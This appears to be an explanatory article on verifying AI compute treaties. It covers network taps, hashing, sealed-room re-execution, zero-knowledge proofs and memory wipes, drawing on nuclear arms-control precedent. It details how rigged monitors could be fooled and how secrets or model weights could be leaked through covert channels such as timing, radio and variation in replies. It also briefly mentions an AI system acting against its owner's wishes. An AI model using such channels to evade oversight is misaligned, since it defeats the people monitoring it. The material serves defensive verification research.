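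When negotiators did want to limit warheads, they used counting rules. Under the START treaty of 1991, every missile of a given type counted as carrying an agreed number of warheads. The Soviet SS-18 counted as carrying ten, so inspectors did not have to establish how many a particular missile actually carried. New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, counted the actual number on each deployed missile. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end, while covers hid their exact shape. If the owner said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check this with a radiation detector. They never had to prove that an object was a real warhead, because an owner would gain nothing by counting dummies towards its limit.

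Counting rules can be rough. Under New START, a bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry many more, and warheads in storage did not count. Yet rivals could agree on large reductions without solving the hardest verification problem. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, the number of warheads in the world fell from more than 60,000 in 1986 to about 13,000, although decades of research had not produced a fully satisfactory way to inspect one.

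### From warheads to data centres

The closest AI equivalent to a limit on launchers would be a limit on chips that doesn't restrict what they compute. Random selection would also work for inspectors' cameras and laptops, but it is much less useful for AI chips because a rigged H100 is very hard to recognise.

Computing is easier to inspect than warheads in one way, because data can be compared exactly. The neutron experiment had to separate a real difference from chance variation, but two cryptographic commitments to what should be the same file either match or do not. Even a 6502 processor could compare two strings of 64 characters. Two rivals could therefore do the heavy computing on their own machines and use a very simple shared device only for the comparison.

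However, a simple device could not monitor the computing itself. Kütt and Glaser's instrument can record at most 20,000 gamma rays per second, while one fast network cable in an AI data centre carries about 50 billion bytes per second. Any monitor that can keep up will need modern chips, which both sides would again have to trust.

The initialization problem is also harder for AI. A warhead hardly changes from year to year, so inspectors can compare many warheads with a single genuine one. A data centre handles different requests every day and regularly gets new models and software, so no permanent reference could show what compliant work looks like. Somebody would have to produce a new reference for each job that inspectors wanted to check.

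Continuous monitoring also gives secrets more opportunities to leak. Each red or green light reveals one bit, so the four measurements in the 2009 exercise revealed at most four bits through the light. A monitor that gave one such answer every second would produce about 31.5 million bits a year, so a monitor rigged by its maker could leak about 4 megabytes of secrets in that time. The monitor would also need protection for years, but some of the seals in the 2009 exercise began to peel off the painted walls within days.

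But continuous work also makes cheating riskier, because a state that misuses a data centre for months faces many random checks instead of one inspection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* relies on this difference to argue that AI can be monitored without a chip that both sides trust.

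## Checking computations when each side trusts only its own devices

The argument comes from *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya. In Cankaya's design, each state uses its own processors to check a data centre's work. The only parts both states have to trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as glass fibres. This puts the design close to grade 1.

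Cankaya wants operators to be able to add the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the monitored hardware's cost. The draft assumes that state A and all its companies may be working together to break the agreement, and that state B and all its companies may be working together to steal A's secrets.

The design is meant for more than limits on computation. Two states might also agree to run only models from an approved list and to forbid certain uses, such as fraud. A monthly total of A's computing would not show whether A had kept to these rules, so Cankaya wants a record that can identify every job.

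### Following one request

Suppose that on 3 March a customer asks a chatbot in A's data centre to translate a letter. The request leaves a record in five steps.

1. The request reaches the chips through a cable, and the translation goes back out the same way. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable, captures both along with everything else on the line.
2. The tap, which B supplied, divides the data into blocks and computes a hash of each one. It does not interpret the contents.
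3. Only the hashes go to B. Each state stores them and notes when they arrived.
4. A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that B's tap sent nothing else.
5. A keeps the data and lists which hashes belong to which job, for example that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 are the reply to request 77.

The hashes here come from the actual traffic, so A cannot make up different traffic later, whereas in the earlier example A wrote the record itself and could commit to a false one. A's list of jobs may still be false, so B tests it by picking hashes at random, perhaps months later. The test takes place in a sealed room on A's site, so the letter never leaves the building.

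1. B sends the numbers of the chosen hashes into the room.
2. A supplies the data behind them, the matching entries from its list and the technical details of the job.
3. Each side's processors confirm that the data match the hashes. They then run the declared computation again to see whether it gives the reported result, which is called re-execution. If A declared that model 7 wrote the translation, model 7 should produce the same translation again.
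4. The processors check that model 7 is on the approved list and that the job was not a forbidden use. An AI system might do part of this by reading the text.
5. The processors compare their verdicts. If they agree, a very short answer leaves the room, such as the numbers of the hashes and the fact that nothing was wrong.

If A cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the test. If re-execution gives a different result, A may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, and the two states have to find out which.

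### Parts that both sides can inspect

An optical splitter copies the light from one fibre into two. The simplest kind is just two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When B's tap sends a hash, a splitter gives A the same light that goes to B.

A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. B uses one to send its choice of hashes into the sealed room. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. A can also attach splitters to check for light travelling the wrong way.

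Both states have to trust these parts, but they are much easier to trust than a modern chip. Either side could also remove a splitter without warning and send it to a laboratory, as the British and Norwegian inspectors could do with some of the modules in their warhead device.

However, a splitter also copies any message hidden in the light. B's tap could send the correct hashes but vary their timing or brightness slightly to leak A's secrets. The hashes therefore pass through a device belonging to A, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward with its own laser and timing. This removes the hidden message but gives A a chance to change the hashes. Another splitter therefore returns a copy of the new signal to B's tap, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

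The customers' traffic needs similar treatment, because A could use it to smuggle out the results of a secret job. Internet packets contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that replaces these with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

If either state chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. Each state's device therefore commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The result has a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 everywhere else. If A's number is 0110 and B's is 1100, the gateway uses 1010. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is.

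The design relies on repeating the work in the sealed room. Cankaya recommends at least three small groups of computers, one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. They should come from different suppliers and share little code, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

### A fast machine that does not know the answer

Rerunning a large model requires powerful chips, and B may not have any that it fully trusts. Cankaya's solution is to keep B's trusted computing base very small, meaning the part that must work correctly for B to be secure. A simple device that B trusts gives the input to a fast machine with ordinary AI chips and collects the result. The trusted device then compares the result with A's claim, which the fast machine never receives.

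Suppose A declares that model 7 wrote a reply, when its chips were running a secret model 9. B's device gives the fast machine model 7 and the request. If the machine does the work properly, its output will not match the reply A declared. Even if A has rigged the machine, the machine can only produce a match by returning the text that model 9 wrote, and it does not have that text. A might try to hide the text in the technical details it supplies with the job, so these would need a strict format.

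In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya described an earlier setup with the same kind of untrusted machine, but it still needed a network tap that both sides trusted. The newer design replaces that tap with B's own, whose output A can check.

### What a rigged device could do

Suppose B has rigged its tap to steal A's models. All the traffic passes through the tap, but its only cable back to B is supposed to carry hashes. If B sends a piece of A's data in place of a hash, A will notice that it doesn't match the hash A calculated. If B hides data in the timing of the light, A's re-sending device removes it. A hidden radio would have to get past A's sensors and shielding.

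B could still use deliberate errors to leak information. Cankaya counts each error as leaking one bit, because B learns whether the tap failed. But if B can choose which of a million hashes to spoil, one error could carry about 20 bits, and ten could carry most of a 256-bit encryption key. That is far too little to steal a model, but A would still want a strict limit on errors, beyond which it could demand an investigation.

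Suppose A has rigged its re-sending device to replace the hash of some secret traffic with that of a harmless file. B's tap finds the difference when it gets its copy back. But the tap can reach B only through the rigged device, and Cankaya lists a secure alarm as an open problem. The draft suggests that the tap could sign its hashes in batches with a secret key, so that B would notice any that A had changed or left out. The tap would then be a hardware anchor that only B has to trust.

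A would do better to take over B's tap and make it sign hashes of traffic that never existed. B would then find nothing wrong in its audits, because every hash would match a harmless job that A could produce on request. The tap is in A's building, and A can practise the attack on copies in secret.

Cankaya's defence is to make the tap too simple to run new software, and to have several devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes. A would have to take over all of them at once without the guards noticing. If A only disabled them, the hashes would stop arriving and B would know something was wrong.

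A rigged processor in the sealed room could do less. If A's processor approves a job that B's rejects, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation. A can therefore block a guilty verdict but cannot turn it into a clean one. For the same reason, B cannot frame A by rigging only its own processor. The third party's computers could help show which of the two was wrong.

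B's equipment in this room handles A's secrets in readable form, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. The room might need only three racks of computers, so guards could protect it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

### How many jobs to check

B can check only a small sample, since repeating all the work would take another data centre. The chance of finding a violation is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of jobs that break the rules and *n* is the number checked.

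The same formula shows what B can conclude from an audit that finds no violations. B solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the violation rate *p*. At any higher rate, an audit would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing, so B can rule out those rates with 95% confidence. For large samples, *p* is close to 3/*n*. The table follows Cankaya's calculations.

| Jobs checked | A clean audit rules out rates above (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate |
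|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |

As before, the total number of jobs hardly matters. Evidence also accumulates across audits. If A cheats at a steady rate, twelve clean monthly audits of 3,000 jobs each rule out a rate above about 0.008%.

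These figures assume that A cannot predict B's choices and that a check always detects a violation. If checks miss half of the violations, B needs about twice as many checks.

A low rate can also allow serious violations. In a data centre with 50,000 H100s, 50 chips can do 0.1% of the work. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need about 19 months to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so monthly audits would probably expose such a training run in time. But planning an attack with a biological weapon might take only a few requests, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

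### Proofs that could replace the sealed room

Zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired the bubble method for warheads, might one day make the sealed room unnecessary. A would prove that a specific model produced a specific reply to a specific request, without showing B any of the three. B could check the proof on its own computer, so none of its devices would need to handle A's data inside the room. B would still need its taps to link the proof to real traffic.

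Both sides know a computation *C*, an input *x* and a result *y*. A proves that it knows secret data *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. The secret data *w* would include the model's parameters, and the input *x* could include the hashes that B already holds.

Such proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya's estimate starts from zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 word fragments. The same chip could do the run itself in roughly half a second.

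Proving only a random sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Each proof takes 803 seconds, so one chip can produce about 108 a day. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, only produced proofs, they could cover about 11,000 requests a day. A day without a failed proof would rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

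That takes little computing power, but 0.028% of 17 billion requests a day is still almost 5 million. The estimate also uses a small model. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya assumes that each proof would take ten times as long, because proving time in the zkLLM tests grew roughly with the square root of model size. The same guarantee would then take 1,000 chips. If proving time grew in proportion to model size instead, the guarantee would take 10,000 chips, or 5% of the fleet.

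Standard systems of this kind hide a model's parameters but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers, which A may also want to keep secret. They calculate with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions at every step, so the result proved may differ slightly from the one the chips produced. Cankaya therefore treats these proofs as a second option in case the technology improves.

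### Getting the same result twice

Rounding is a problem for ordinary re-execution too, because the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. In a language model, a difference like this can occasionally change which word comes next.

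If B accepts small differences, A can send messages by choosing among the acceptable versions of each reply. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even the best statistical checks would let A send about 0.1 bits per word fragment. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 fragments per second, A could send 40 million bits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is fully busy and A controls all the replies.

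Exact re-execution would close this gap. Cankaya argues that it is possible if A records five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact version of the model
- how the work was divided among the chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together

Only the last of these changes while a model is running. Cankaya has exactly re-executed a model with 4 billion parameters, using software that imitates the order in which the chip adds numbers, though the software is not yet optimized for speed. DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results however the requests are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed.

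One reader of the draft objected that every part of the software has to be reproducible at the same time, and that any update could break this. Cankaya replied that several widely used programs for running models already give identical results on repeated runs. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya agrees that training is a separate problem and would probably start by checking the computations that run models, relying on audits of finished models in the meantime.

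### Telling errors from cheating

A check may fail because A cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory, or because the checking software misjudged an unusual case. The failure alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

If an honest job fails its check once in 10,000 times, an audit of 3,000 jobs has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The agreement would soon collapse if B treated every alarm as a violation, but if A can always blame a fault, audits do little to deter it from cheating. The state in the earlier example has 10 to gain from cheating and 40 to lose. Even if an audit is certain to flag the cheating, when there is only a 20% chance that B concludes it was deliberate, the expected penalty is 8, so the state cheats.

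B can learn more by counting alarms over time. In a year of monthly audits, an honest state would cause about four alarms. A state that cheated on 0.1% of its jobs would cause about 40, and B could tell the two apart without knowing what caused any single alarm. But a state that cheated on 0.01% would cause about seven, which an honest state could also cause by chance.

The reader who raised the objection about software pointed out that a cheat could stay within this range until B learned to ignore alarms. This is a bigger problem when an AI system judges what a request was for, because such judgements are probably wrong much more often than memory chips fail.

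Cankaya proposes measuring the usual errors in advance and agreeing on a procedure in which A discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. The draft does not specify this procedure, which may be the hardest part to negotiate. A would have to promise to reveal secrets whenever a fault persists, and B could deliberately cause faults to obtain those secrets.

Deterrence also assumes that the cheater fears being caught. Another reader noted that this might not be true of an AI system acting against its owner's wishes.

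### What the taps miss

Taps at the edge of a data centre record only what enters and leaves. As Cankaya explained in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a tap misses traffic that stays on lower levels of the network. A secret training run could therefore go on inside the building, and the taps would only make it difficult to get the finished model out.

The table compares three ways to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. Cankaya and colleagues estimated the first and third rates, and the second is roughly what Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could achieve.

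| Method | Rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences in replies, without exact re-execution | 40 million bits per second | Less than 3 days |
| Hidden signals by radio or through power lines | 1,000 bits per second | About 250 years |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | About 20 million years |

Some secrets are much shorter than a model. A page describing a better training method has about 20,000 bits and would take 20 seconds to leak at the second rate. The design is therefore better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at stopping secret research.

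Like MIRI's draft treaty, it also depends on guards and inspectors, so a state that rejects the other's chips would still have to admit the other's personnel. They would have to watch what equipment people touch and whether anyone leaves with a disk.

The design does not cover data centres that A has not declared. One reader stressed that the two states would at least need a chip-tracking method they both trusted, because otherwise A's government and companies could build a data centre without B knowing. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of the draft, considering it more a political problem than a technical one.

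A developer could also split training between declared and undeclared sites. As with the slow links between pods, monitored chips could generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning while undeclared chips used them to improve the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer might need to hide only 5% of its computing to do this. Re-execution would make it harder, because the developer would have to keep loading new versions of the model past the taps, and re-running the declared model might not reproduce the attempts.

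### Prototypes and tests

Nobody appears to have built the whole system yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software, where it handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, more than 2,500 times as much. Researchers at Rice University had already built a device that cleans traffic at about that speed, but it was a reprogrammed commercial switch, which a rival would have no reason to trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months.

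The splitters also need testing. Each one takes some of the light from the original cable, and it is not clear how well the fastest cables inside a data centre would work with less light. Amodo Design, a hardware firm that develops equipment for checking AI agreements, is studying this.

Amodo Design has also tested a way to erase a computer's memory and prove that it was erased, which it describes in *Memory Wipes*. This could expose or disrupt a secret training run, which has to store its unfinished model somewhere. To run the wipe, B sends a starting number, and A's machine uses it to calculate a series of hashes until they fill its memory. B then asks for the values at random places.

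If A had used some of the memory for other data, it would have to recalculate the missing values, and B allows too little time for that. With a limit of one millisecond, the processor in Amodo's test could calculate about 41,000 hashes, but recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536.

Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured the speed on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used the result to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks, but could take more than 24 hours with them. The disk in the test was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160.

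If A had to wipe every tray once a day, it would lose about 3% of its working time if the trays had no disks, and all of it if they did. Amodo is therefore considering data centres that keep their disks away from the chips. A would also have to wipe connected machines at the same time, since it could otherwise move its data from one to another.

Other tests have used only software. *Fides*, an openly available test program, simulates a machine that adds one forbidden training step to each period of otherwise permitted work. Random checks had about a 46% chance of catching the step in any one period, and in one demonstration they caught it in the third period. The records are simulated, so the program tests the sampling and the cryptography but not the taps.

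*Fides* also summarises Amodo's assessment of 17 engineering tasks for a similar monitoring plan. Only four were under way, and most of the others had not started or were not on track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author has recommended grants for this work, estimates that the technology for that plan would take one to two years to prepare. Cankaya hopes for weeks or months, but that figure covers only installing a finished system. Each state would also want its own experts to spend time trying to break the system before relying on it.
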